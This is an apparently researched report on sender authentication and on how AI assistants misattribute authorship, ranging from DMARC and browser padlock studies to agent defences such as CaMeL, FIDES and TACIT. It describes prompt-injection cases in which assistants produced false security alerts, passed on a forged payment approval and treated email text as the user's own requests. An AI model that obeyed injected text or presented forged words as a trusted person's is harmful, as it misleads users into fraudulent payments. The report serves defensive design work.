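The ministry was particularly worried about "gov.sg", the sender name government agencies have used for texts since July 2024. Agencies don't use it on iMessage or Google Messages, but people who trust it in texts might trust it there too. In November 2025 the police therefore ordered Apple and Google to block or filter accounts that imitated government names. The companies also had to hide unknown senders' profile names or make them less prominent than the phone numbers. Profile names are as easy to fake as display names in email.

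Something similar happened on Facebook. In September 2025, the police ordered Meta to act against scams that impersonated certain office holders. They then saw fewer such scams, but MHA's *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) reports that scammers "pivoted" to impersonating people the order didn't cover. The second order extended the protection to other office holders and to people the police considered likely to be impersonated.

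Protecting a name also doesn't stop criminals from claiming it by other means. In Singapore, cases of scammers posing as government officials more than doubled in 2025, to 3,363, even though "gov.sg" texts had been in use for over a year. In 81.8% of all scam cases that year, the scammer persuaded victims to transfer the money themselves and never controlled their accounts.

### What email attackers use instead

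Email attackers can get around DMARC in several ways without breaking it. The invented ServiceNow exchange, for example, came from a lookalike address. Baskin (2026) found that hijacked and fake threads made up 28.1% of the business email compromise that Sublime Security saw in 2025. Hijackers often work from a stolen account, whose messages pass the same checks as the owner's. Nearly a third of email attacks in Baskin's data used newer or less familiar online services, such as form builders and file-transfer sites. When the service sends the message, the message can pass DMARC for the service's domain.

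We would expect this if DMARC had pushed attackers towards other methods, but it doesn't prove that DMARC did so. Baskin's shares cover a single year and one company's customers, and stolen accounts would be useful to a criminal even if anyone could forge an address. The shares could also rise even if no attacker changed methods, because when mail servers reject more exact forgeries, other attacks make up a higher proportion of those that remain.

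The safest conclusion from both countries is that when owners protect a name and receivers enforce the protection, criminals find it harder to use that exact name on that channel. Singapore's phone companies saw the same effect with calls. After they began blocking calls from abroad that falsely showed local numbers, IMDA counted 18 million international calls with the local +65 prefix in the first nine months of 2023, down from about 700 million a year earlier. Whether total fraud falls depends on how easily criminals can switch to something else, and most seem to have found that fairly easy. Fraud might have grown even more without the protection, but the figures can't show whether it would have, because we can't observe the same country without the rule.

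### When the reader's own software makes the connection

The OCBC thread is the closest precedent for the clerk's summary. The criminals sent their text under the bank's name, and the customer's own phone placed it beneath years of genuine messages from the bank. The clerk's assistant likewise credited a pasted quotation to her manager. In both cases, the reader's own software made the connection, and the reader had no obvious reason to question it.

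Email programs can do this without a language model. Many mail services automatically add invitations to the user's calendar, where they can appear among real meetings even if a filter blocks the email. Baskin found that in late 2025, more than 20% of callback phishing, which asks the victim to phone a number, arrived as calendar invitations.

An assistant that draws on several channels could also repeat the iMessage problem. If it combined the clerk's emails, texts and chat messages into one summary of what her manager had said, a message from an unchecked channel would look as reliable as one from a checked one.

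Singapore's remedy would be hard to copy for AI assistants, however. The phones treated texts with the same sender name as coming from the same sender, so the authorities could leave that rule alone and control who was allowed to use the name. The clerk's assistant instead inferred from an email's layout and wording that her manager had written something, and a registry can't control who types her manager's name into the body of a message.

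## Do people notice and understand labels that say who sent a message?

In Singapore, texts from unregistered sender names arrive with the label "Likely-SCAM". A label like this helps only if people notice it, understand it and act on it. Most research on this question is about web browsers, which have long had indicators meant to show people whose website they are visiting.

### Browser labels in 2006 and 2007

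Browsers used to show a padlock when a site encrypted its connection to the user with HTTPS. For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to pick out the fakes among a set of websites. The participants were wrong about 40% of the time, and 23% of them never looked at the padlock, the address bar or the browser's other cues. They knew that some sites were fake, so people busy with something else would probably do worse.

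Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) asked people to pay attention to a toolbar that warned about suspicious sites, but many failed to look at it. Others explained its warnings away because the page looked right. According to Dhamija and colleagues, people in that research still gave information to fake sites 34% of the time.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine tasks on its website. The bank normally showed each customer a picture they had chosen, and told them not to enter a password if the picture was missing. The researchers first removed the signs of encryption, then the picture, and finally put a full-page warning in front of the login page. The table shows how many people entered a password anyway, leaving out those whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm.

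| What people saw | All participants | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No picture, only a notice about an upgrade | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Everyone saw these clues in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people more suspicious by the time the warning appeared. People playing a role were less careful than those using their own accounts, which suggests that laboratory studies can exaggerate carelessness. But even people with their own money at stake rarely reacted when a reassuring sign was missing. The picture may also have done some harm, because at least one participant ignored the warning page after he went on to see the right picture and was reassured by it.

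Browser makers also tried showing more information about a site's owner. A company could buy an "extended validation" certificate, which required the issuer to check that the company was a real legal entity. Internet Explorer 7 then turned the address bar green on the company's site. Jackson, Simon and colleagues asked 27 people to judge 12 sites each (*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, 2007). The green bar didn't help them recognise fakes. People who had read the browser's help file were more likely to accept both real and fake sites, apparently because several of them expected a warning on every fake.

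Warnings worked better in this study. Sites with lookalike addresses fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one. Nobody accepted a site that the browser had blocked.

These studies were small and tested browsers that are now obsolete. Later researchers repeated parts of them with many more people. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, 482 people logged in to a simulated bank over several days, and 73% entered their password after the security image disappeared.

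### Why browsers dropped the company name and the padlock

By 2019 Chrome showed the name and country of a company with an extended validation certificate beside the web address. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, hid the name from 1% of users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of installations. People who didn't see the name were no more likely to leave a site, and they submitted forms and filled in saved card details at almost the same rates. Of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, only one had a clear drop in visits.

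The sites in this experiment were genuine, so it doesn't show how people would react if a fake site lacked the name and also had an odd address. In one survey, Thompson and colleagues showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country beside the company name, such as Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it. In another of their surveys, more than 1,000 people saw a Google login page at a suspicious address, and none of the ways of highlighting the domain made a significant difference. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that people are confident they can tell whose site an address belongs to, but are easily misled.

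Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar and into a menu in September 2019. The Chrome Security UX team's *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* explains that people don't seem to protect themselves, for example by withholding a password, when the name changes or disappears. Safari had dropped the name the year before, and Firefox planned to do so that October, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*.

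Some people did rely on the padlock, but they misunderstood it. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey of 1,880 people in which only 11% gave the padlock's intended meaning, that the connection was encrypted, and nothing more. In the same survey, 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe, and 30% thought it meant that the site respected their privacy. A criminal's website can also have an encrypted connection. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the Chrome team as saying that nearly all phishing sites had one.

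Respondents also said whether they would order plants from an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who mentioned seeing the padlock, 89% would have ordered, compared with 69% of the rest. Only about a fifth of those who noticed it was missing would have ordered. The question mentioned safety, which probably made people look harder than usual. Still, the answers suggest that a padlock made some people more willing to buy from a shop they didn't know.

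In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a settings icon, which Google chose partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'", as 9to5Google reported. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, so it still warned people about the exception but no longer reassured them about the normal case. In their slides, Thompson and colleagues compare this with a car, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light.

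### Warnings and sender labels in email

For *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent forged emails to their own accounts at 35 email services. At least some of the emails reached the inbox at 34 services, but only nine services ever showed a warning. When the forged address belonged to one of the user's contacts, 25 services added real details such as the contact's photo or past emails. As in the OCBC case, the reader's own software made the forgery more believable. One Czech service put a green check mark and the words "trusted address" beside a forged sender.

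To test whether a warning would help, Hu and Wang recruited 488 people for what they said was a survey about email habits. Ten days after the survey, they emailed the participants while posing as the support team of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site they had used for recruitment. Only one group's email included a text warning. Among people who opened the email, 46 of 94 (48.9%) clicked its link without the warning, compared with 32 of 86 (37.2%) with it.

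This is one of the more realistic tests, since people were reading their own email and didn't know they were still in a study. If the difference is real, the warning prevented about a quarter of the clicks. But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the warning may have had little or no effect. Even with the warning, more than a third of the people who opened the email clicked.

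When one domain sends a message for another, Gmail adds a milder label after the sender's address: "via" and the domain that sent it. In *Understanding the Viability of Gmail's Origin Indicator for Identifying the Sender* (2023), Liu, Sun and colleagues showed 180 Gmail users an email from alerts@chase.com in a copy of Gmail's interface. A third of them saw no label, a third saw "via chasesupport.com" and a third saw "via r1xaz.xyz".

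| | No label | via chasesupport.com | via r1xaz.xyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered seeing "via" | – | 95% | 83% |
| Would click the button in the email | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| Mentioned the "via" domain when explaining who sent the email | – | 13% | 15% |

The differences in clicking weren't statistically significant. Even with the meaningless r1xaz.xyz on the screen, 85% said the sender was Chase, and most of them were very confident. Half of those who saw a label said they didn't know what "via" meant, and few clicked it to find out.

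The researchers then asked people to think about the label. Thirteen of the 60 who had seen r1xaz.xyz now connected it with a scam or another security risk. Of those who had seen chasesupport.com, 16 thought it belonged to Chase, and two took the label as a sign that the email was genuine. An attacker can choose the domain that appears after "via", and a plausible one can make the label reassure people instead of warning them.

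People in this study only said what they would do, and they had no money at risk. Even so, the results show why noticing a label isn't enough. The label "via r1xaz.xyz" is accurate, but readers must work out whether Chase uses that domain, and most have no way of knowing.

People may misread "verified" on an incoming call much as they misread the browser padlock. The percentages for browsers may not apply to calls, though, because someone whose phone is ringing has only a few seconds to decide and may be expecting the call.

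### A check mark on a forged UPS email

In May 2023 Google began showing a blue check mark beside the names of some companies in Gmail. Morris (2023), in *Gmail gets on board the blue checkmark bandwagon*, describes the mark as a way for companies to verify their identities and protect people from scammers. The mark extended BIMI, an existing scheme that displays a company's logo beside its authenticated emails.

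Within a month, a scammer sent an email that had the check mark and appeared to come from the delivery company UPS. Chris Plummer, a security professional in New Hampshire, noticed it in his inbox and traced it from a Facebook account through a British network and Microsoft's email service to Gmail. He reported it to Google on 31 May. Google closed the report as "won't fix – intended behavior" but reopened it the next day after he appealed, according to CyberScoop's *Security professional’s tweet forces big change to Google email authentication*.

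Google had given the check mark to messages that passed DMARC and either SPF or DKIM. SPF was probably the weak point, since many companies authorise a large provider's shared servers. Jonathan Rudenberg, a security researcher, reproduced the problem by sending forged emails to Gmail through Microsoft's service. Google blamed a third party's security flaw and began requiring a valid DKIM signature. Microsoft told Rudenberg that the receiving provider was responsible for checking incoming mail.

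The new rule blocked this method, but a phishing email from a company's own support chatbot, like De Ceukelaire's, could still get the check mark. Plummer worried that people would trust the mark, and a phishing email that carries it by mistake may be more dangerous than one with no label.

### Do people believe the summary more than the message?

Researchers who attack assistants tend to think that phishing is more convincing when it comes through an assistant. Andi Ahmeti of Permiso said the most interesting result of the Copilot attack was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). This is his impression of his own demonstration. To measure the effect, someone would have to show one group a phishing email and another group an assistant's summary of it, then compare how many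 people in each did what the attacker wanted. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and even loosely related ones are few.

One of these concerns web searches. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested how people responded to AI summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of something. The summaries were more persuasive for people who trusted AI more. With summaries about benefits, for example, attitudes differed significantly from the control group's only among people above a certain level of trust. This suggests that an assistant's reputation can make its words more persuasive. But an opinion about a public issue is very different from a belief that a manager approved an invoice, and the comparison doesn't show whether people would have believed the original sources less.

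In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious they found 35 phishing emails written by a language model. The more credible the sender seemed, the less suspicious they found the email (a correlation of −0.44). Personal details were also associated with less suspicion (−0.49). A summary that names the clerk's manager may therefore make her less suspicious, though correlations between ratings can't prove that the name itself causes this.

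A summary could also protect people by leaving out the logo and urgent tone that make a phishing email persuasive, making a strange request easier to notice. But it can also leave out useful clues, such as spelling mistakes, an odd address or the indentation around a quotation. The overall effect probably depends on the email and the assistant, so it needs measuring.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) studied people who sort reported emails with an AI agent's help. The experimenters deliberately labelled some malicious emails harmless and attached an explanation borrowed from a similar genuine email. Researchers could adapt this design to summaries by naming the wrong sender in some of them and measuring how often people open the original message to check.

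### Which labels are worth showing?

The browser studies suggest that it is better to label exceptions, because people rarely notice when a reassuring sign is missing. A mark on every email that passes DMARC would have the same weaknesses as the browser padlock. A warning on the few that fail is more promising, but only if it stays rare, since people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time.

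Business emails are full of quoted replies that nobody has verified, so an assistant that flagged every one would soon train the clerk to ignore the flag. It could instead flag only quotations that matter to a decision, such as a reply that approves a payment or changes a bank account.

The flag also has to state what was checked and what wasn't. "Via r1xaz.xyz" failed partly because readers had to work out what it meant. "Verified" has the opposite fault, because it gives a conclusion without stating what it applies to.

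A label's position also matters. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised phishing much better when the browser made them look at the address bar, and other work that supports showing information when and where someone needs it. For the clerk, that means showing the label beside the sentence about the approval, and again when she is about to pay. A note at the top of the original email wouldn't help her much if she reads only the summary.

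When a mistake would be serious, the safest design doesn't depend on the user reading anything. *Beware the Downgrading of Secure Electronic Mail* (Wiese, Lausch and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test of an email program that steered people towards safe actions. Those who used it stayed safe, while the control group fell for phishing. The test had only 18 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Jackson's study, in which the blocked page fooled nobody.

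Email services deliver many messages they can't verify because blocking them would also lose legitimate mail, and Hu and Wang point out that users would leave a service that did that. The clerk's company can let the supplier's email through and block only the payment, by having its payment software hold the €18,000 until the manager approves it from her own account. Some genuine payments would go out late, especially when she is on holiday, so the company would have to decide how large a payment must be to justify the delay.

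## How can software keep track of authorship without relying on the model?

Payment software that holds the €18,000 can identify who approves the invoice because the manager has to log in. An assistant works with names that people typed, but its developers don't have to rely on the model to keep track of them. Ordinary software can record where each passage came from before the model reads it, then add the names after the model has finished. Probes that detect role confusion can't replace this record because they don't distinguish one correspondent from another. Most of the necessary parts already exist, including the checks that the clerk's mail server has made.

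### Start with the mail server's own result

Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, specifies a header field called Authentication-Results, in which a receiving server records its SPF, DKIM and DMARC results. For the supplier's email, part of it could be:

`Authentication-Results: buyer.example; dkim=pass header.d=supplier.example; dmarc=pass header.from=supplier.example`

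The field starts with the name of the organisation that made the checks, followed by each result and the part of the message that the check examined. Kucherawy intended the field for programs, which can use it to filter mail or can translate its contents for readers.

Anyone can write such a line. The supplier could add one to its own outgoing email, stating that buyer.example had checked the message and passed it. The field often has no signature, so a program can't tell a forged line from a real one by reading it. Kucherawy therefore requires the receiving server to delete any incoming copy that names the server's own organisation as its source, unless it arrived directly from another trusted server. Programs should ignore the field until an administrator has confirmed that the server does this.

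Authentication results copied inside a message are a separate danger. Suppose the supplier attaches an email that seems to come from the manager, with an Authentication-Results field from buyer.example. Mail servers generally don't clean up the headers of attached messages, so a forged field would remain. Even a genuine field would describe a check made before the message left the company, and someone could have altered the message since then. Kucherawy advises mail programs to ignore these copies, and an assistant should also ignore results pasted into the text.

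It is safest to give the assistant's software the authentication result separately from the email, as a database entry that only the company's own servers can write. Kucherawy suggests a similar arrangement between mail servers, which would prevent outsiders from forging a result. The entry should also leave missing information missing. If the field is absent, the software can conclude nothing about the message, and if the server recorded that it made no checks, the software shouldn't treat that as a failure.

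### Divide the visible text into labelled passages

The software next extracts the text that the clerk would see, as Gibney recommends. Developers can't count on the mail system to remove hidden text. Gibney found that Outlook's editor strips hidden styling from pasted text, but the styling survived when a program sent the message. Mail programs can also display the same email differently, so the best source is the text displayed in the clerk's own program.

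The software then divides this text into passages and stores each with a source label:

| Passage | Text | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | "Our invoice for €18,000 is attached." | supplier.example (passed DMARC) |
| p2 | "I approve the payment." | supplier.example (passed DMARC), quoting "manager@buyer.example" (unchecked) |

Software can usually recognise a quoted reply by its indentation or the line with a name and time. If it misses the quotation, it gives p2 the same label as p1, which is less informative but still true. The dangerous mistake is to name the manager as the source of p2, as the customer-support program did with the false refund approval in De Ceukelaire's test.

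The model can read the labels but cannot change the stored ones. If the supplier writes "the manager is the verified author of p2" in the email, the model may treat this as true, but the entry for p2 stays the same.

### Let ordinary code print the names

The developer can ask the model to choose a passage and a category from a fixed list rather than write a finished sentence. The model might return "p2, approval". Ordinary code then looks up the label and fills in a template: "The email from supplier.example contains a reply under your manager's name: 'I approve the payment.' We couldn't check who wrote the reply."

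The restriction on the model's output is important because a model that could also write freely might add "Your manager is happy with the invoice", and the accurate label on p2 wouldn't help. A developer who wants free-form summaries could have code print a heading above each one, such as "Summary of an email from supplier.example". That would keep the source visible, though the summary could still contain a false statement about the manager.

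Code can copy quotations directly from the store. If the model writes them itself, code can compare them with the stored passage, ignoring differences in line breaks or quotation mark style but not in wording. It should check only the passage the model cited, because a search of the whole mailbox might find "I approve the payment" in a genuine email about another invoice.

A match doesn't show that the extract is fair. In the manager's message to the project list, the sentence approving the payment came just before a request to wait for the missing parts. Showing the sentences on either side would help, but it would make the summary longer.

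The software could also search the company's mail archive for the manager's original reply. If it finds the words in a message from her account, in the same thread and about the same invoice, it can link to that message and name her as the source. Without quotable signatures, this is probably the best check available short of asking her. Finding nothing in the clerk's mailbox means little, since the manager may have written only to the supplier, but a failed search of a complete company archive is much more suspicious.

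### "The supplier says that the manager says yes"

The rule behind these labels is older than language models. In 1992 computer scientists at Digital Equipment Corporation worked out how a computer should treat a request that reaches it through several other machines. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, use the term "principal" for anything that can be the source of a statement, such as a person, a company or an encryption key. Their logic needs three expressions:

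- *A says s* means that we can proceed as though A had uttered the statement s.
- *A speaks for B* means that whenever A says something, we can conclude that B says it too.
- *A quoting B says s*, written *A | B says s*, is equivalent to *A says (B says s)*.

They add a warning about quoting, that "A could be mistaken or lying".

Let *K* be the supplier's DKIM key, *S* the supplier, *M* the manager and *y* the statement that the company should pay. The clerk's software can then reason as follows:

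1. *K says (M says y)*, because the signed email contains a reply under the manager's name.
2. *K speaks for S*, because the key belongs to the supplier's domain.
3. Therefore *S says (M says y)*, or equivalently *S | M says y*.

No rule allows the software to remove "S says" from line 3 and conclude *M says y*. If the supplier invented the reply, all three lines would still be true, but that conclusion would be false.

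The conclusion would be different if the supplier spoke for the manager. Line 3 would then give *M says (M says y)*. If we also assume that the manager is right about her own statements, we get *M says y*.

But the supplier can't give itself this authority. The logic's "handoff" rule lets us conclude that *S speaks for M* if *M* says so, or if someone who already speaks for *M* says so. An email in which the supplier claims to represent the manager establishes only *S says (S speaks for M)*. Lampson and colleagues also mention restricted versions of "speaks for", with which the manager can grant limited authority, for example by letting a deputy speak for her only on invoices below €5,000.

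The faulty summary, "Your manager approved the €18,000 payment", means *M says y*, but the assistant had evidence only for *S says (M says y)*. Code can prevent this error by keeping every "says" in a label unless the store contains a matching "speaks for" record, so prevention doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

Lampson and colleagues also separate the "trusted computing base", the small part of a system that security depends on, from the parts that can misbehave without affecting security. Here the trusted part includes the mail server and the code that extracts, stores and prints passages. The model is outside the trusted part and can still leave out something important, but it can't put the wrong name on a quotation.

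*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies the idea of principals to systems of AI agents. It counts an agent as a principal only if its contributions are individually attributable, so two agents that edit a shared text without a record of who wrote what wouldn't qualify.

### Carrying labels through an agent's work

An agent that can make payments must keep its authorship labels through several steps. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on Willison's "Dual LLM" idea, in which one model plans the work and another, without tools, reads untrusted text.

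Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe how CaMeL runs the plan in a custom interpreter and tags each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers. The plan is written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that CaMeL's plan also can't depend on what the tools return. That would rule out a request like "read my email and do whatever my manager asks".

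*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system that replaces untrusted text with a variable. The planning model receives `#read_emails_0` instead of the supplier's words. It can query the other model about the variable and limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Before a consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels on the decision and on the data it uses.

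A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker little room for hidden instructions, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow consequential actions based on one. Such a policy would be a mistake for the clerk's invoice, because if the planner's question is whether the manager has approved the payment, a false "yes" is enough to get the supplier paid.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

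| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

If we weight the four areas equally, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Many failures were intentional. Some banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to stop. Other failures occurred because the model confused variable names, and newer models should do better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

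Costa and colleagues removed attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking data, so the zeros don't show whether FIDES would stop a false summary. By this standard, the false statement "your manager approved the payment" would not count as a successful attack until the agent paid. The researchers also acknowledge that a malicious email could make the reading model return an empty summary.

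### What the checks cost

Kolluri and colleagues say such defences can stop an agent from completing up to 30% of tasks, but they consider the usual comparison unfair. An unprotected agent looks better partly because the benchmark lets it act freely, whereas real products often require a person to approve each consequential action. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8 and completed a similar share of tasks.

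The paper's own agent, Prudentia, adds a planner that is given the rules and designed to avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text once, instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user is interrupted once instead of ten times. But if the clerk endorsed the supplier's whole email, the software would treat the quoted approval as trusted too. The software should ask her about that passage separately and show where it came from. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the origin of data in such requests, but leave the design to future work.

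Newer systems reduce task completion less than earlier ones in their developers' own tests. ToolFence checks where each detail of an action came from, so it can stop an attacker who changes only the account number in a payment. In AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.0 percentage points. On a subset of tasks, it took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. ToolFence still depends on language models to turn the user's request into permissions and to review missing ones, but it keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the permissions.

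*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of at most three points on full benchmarks. Its system had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. However, the tested version was more permissive than the one the full mathematical guarantee covers.

With checks on individual details, the agent at the clerk's company could take the bank account number only from the company's supplier records and accept an approval only from the manager's own account. The invoice email could then supply the amount without determining where the money goes or who approved the payment.

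*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two more designs, NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted data through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks that data's influence on sensitive details of an action. But good benchmark results don't yet show reliable control over a whole workflow. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a September 2026 review, found no demonstration that such controls reliably prevent invalid approvals or evidence from leading to consequential actions.

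### Keeping the words away from the model

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems like CaMeL lose a value's label once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. The paper's system, TACIT, therefore keeps confidential text in a sealed container. The agent's model receives a placeholder, while the user sees the actual text through a separate channel.

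When secrets were in the container, none reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the container, secrets stayed safe in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, one injection succeeded, and TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL.

TACIT protects secrets rather than authorship, but a mail program could use the same separate channel for quotations. The model would choose p2, and the program would show the clerk the stored words without letting the model reword them. A model still has to read the text to summarize it. TACIT can give the text to a second, trusted model and keep its answer sealed. This preserves the label, but the answer may still be wrong.

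### Signed messages between agents

If the manager also has an agent, that agent could send her signed approval to the clerk's agent, so nobody has to infer her identity from an email's layout. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The user would create a digital authorisation cryptographically tied to their identity.

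Lampson and colleagues call this a handoff. The manager says that her agent speaks for her on certain invoices, so the clerk's software can conclude *M says y* when her agent signs an approval for one of them. If the supplier's agent signs a message stating that the manager approved, the software can conclude only *S says (M says y)*.

In late 2026 this field consists of several partial proposals. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) describes SAGA, which separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests. VERA records who has delegated authority to whom, and can cancel one delegation without cutting off an agent that has another valid one. The survey also covers the authorisation rules for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and calls such industry standards "emerging".

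Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. But the survey notes that a model may choose how much authority to grant, and if it chose wrongly, the permission would still be valid. A signature also can't show that the manager knew about the approval. If someone tricked her agent into signing it, the clerk would receive an approval with a genuine signature from a confused deputy, which is more convincing than a pasted quotation.

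### Paraphrases, blended sources and missing checks

Code can check an exact quotation by matching it against the original, but it can't check a paraphrase such as "Your manager is fine with the invoice" this way. PACE has the same difficulty when it looks for protected text in an agent's actions. Li and colleagues compare the text in several encodings, and acknowledge that this misses paraphrases, translations and text split into fragments. Another model could judge whether a paraphrase is faithful, but the clerk would then be relying on a model again.

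A sentence may also combine several sources. One of the labelling schemes that Costa and colleagues describe records everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data. If the assistant summarises the supplier's email together with a genuine email from the manager, the label becomes

{supplier} ∪ {manager} = {supplier, manager}

The label is correct, but it doesn't show the clerk which of them mentioned the approval. The software could avoid this by having the model summarise each email without access to the others. Every summary would then have one sender, but some would be useless, because a reply like "Yes, go ahead" means little without the question it answers.

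Even a precise label shows only where the words came from, not whether they are true. DMARC has the same limit, since the supplier's own email can pass the check and still contain lies.

The design also depends on the assistant's software receiving the mail server's authentication result. A connector, the program that fetches email for an assistant, might drop the result and pass on only the sender's name, the subject and the text. It might also merge the headers and the body into one text, as Gibney's test program did, and a real result would then be mixed with words that the sender had typed.

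It isn't clear how common either problem is in commercial assistants. Google's guide to Gemini's protections against malicious content covers warnings and filtering but doesn't mention sender checks. Gemini may still receive the results of those checks, and there seems to be no published survey of what connectors pass on. A company can test its own assistant by sending it an email and inspecting what the connector returns.

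## Which promises about authorship should an assistant make?

The clerk is unlikely to inspect what a connector returns. She relies on what the company behind her assistant undertakes to do, and on somebody noticing if it doesn't. An attribution guarantee is a stated promise about how an assistant names the source of what it reports, with a way to check whether it keeps the promise. Six promises seem worth considering:

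1. The assistant never presents text from a message as its own words, its provider's or the user's.
2. It calls a sender verified only for what the mail server checked, which is normally the domain.
3. It reports quoted or forwarded words as claims by whoever sent them.
4. It links each statement that it attributes to someone to the passage behind it.
5. It reports a failed or missing check as "unknown".
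6. It discloses that it wrote an email when it did.

A provider can reliably keep a promise that ordinary code enforces, and a customer can test it with a few prepared emails. For a promise that depends on the model, the provider can honestly offer at most a measured error rate.

### Text from a message never appears in another voice

Code can keep the model's text from being mistaken for a message from the provider by controlling where it appears. The mail service can put anything the model writes after reading the supplier's email in a box headed "Summary of an email from supplier.example", and show its own security alerts where the model can't write. The false alerts that researchers produced in Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT would then have looked like part of a stranger's email or web page. Some readers might still have followed them, but not because they seemed to come from Google or Microsoft.

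It is harder to stop others from speaking as the user, because a model can mistake an email's text for the user's request without displaying anything. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argued that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. Since then, OpenAI has found that training models to rank instructions by trust level makes them more resistant to prompt injections in tool outputs. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company's latest models scored so well on the usual robustness tests that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find harder cases.

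This is real progress, but in Edelman and colleagues' tests, several recent models still gave forged requests most of a user's authority. A provider can promise that its code won't let an email authorise a payment, but it can't promise that the model will never be confused about who is speaking.

Drafts need an exception. A clerk's reply about an invoice may have to repeat the amount from the supplier's email, and that amount becomes part of her own statement when she sends the reply. Until then, the drafting tool could highlight everything that came from the supplier, including a sentence like "my manager has approved the payment".

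### "Verified" covers only what the server checked

Code can enforce this promise completely if it takes the authentication result from the mail server and stops the model from writing "verified" itself. A stranger using the display name "Your manager" would appear as attacker.example. A customer-service agent could no longer treat a typed From address as proof that the customer wrote the message.

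A promise to name the domain that passed authentication doesn't help against a criminal who registers the lookalike suppiler.example, because that domain can pass too. It also doesn't help if a thief is using the supplier's real account. Readers may take "verified" to mean more than the server checked, as they did with the browser padlock, so "sent from supplier.example" is better wording.

To help with lookalike domains, code could also show whether the company has received mail from the domain before. "First email from suppiler.example" would look odd if the company had been paying the real supplier for ten years. A real supplier that had just changed its domain would get the same notice, but the company could confirm the change by phone.

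### Quoted words are the sender's claims

The clerk's whole email came from supplier.example, so code can always attribute all of it to that domain. The summary can also mention "a reply under your manager's name", but only if software or the model recognises the quotation.

A provider that allows free-form summaries should test the model on threads whose authors the provider knows, and measure how often the model writes statements like "your manager approved the payment" under an accurate heading.

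This promise would have prevented the clerk's original misattribution. An assistant that kept it would also have presented the false refund approval in De Ceukelaire's test as the customer's claim, and the invented ServiceNow exchange as part of one stranger's email. In Gibney's forged thread, the false amount might still have reached the summary, but attributed to the email's sender. The promise doesn't protect against lies that senders tell in their own words.

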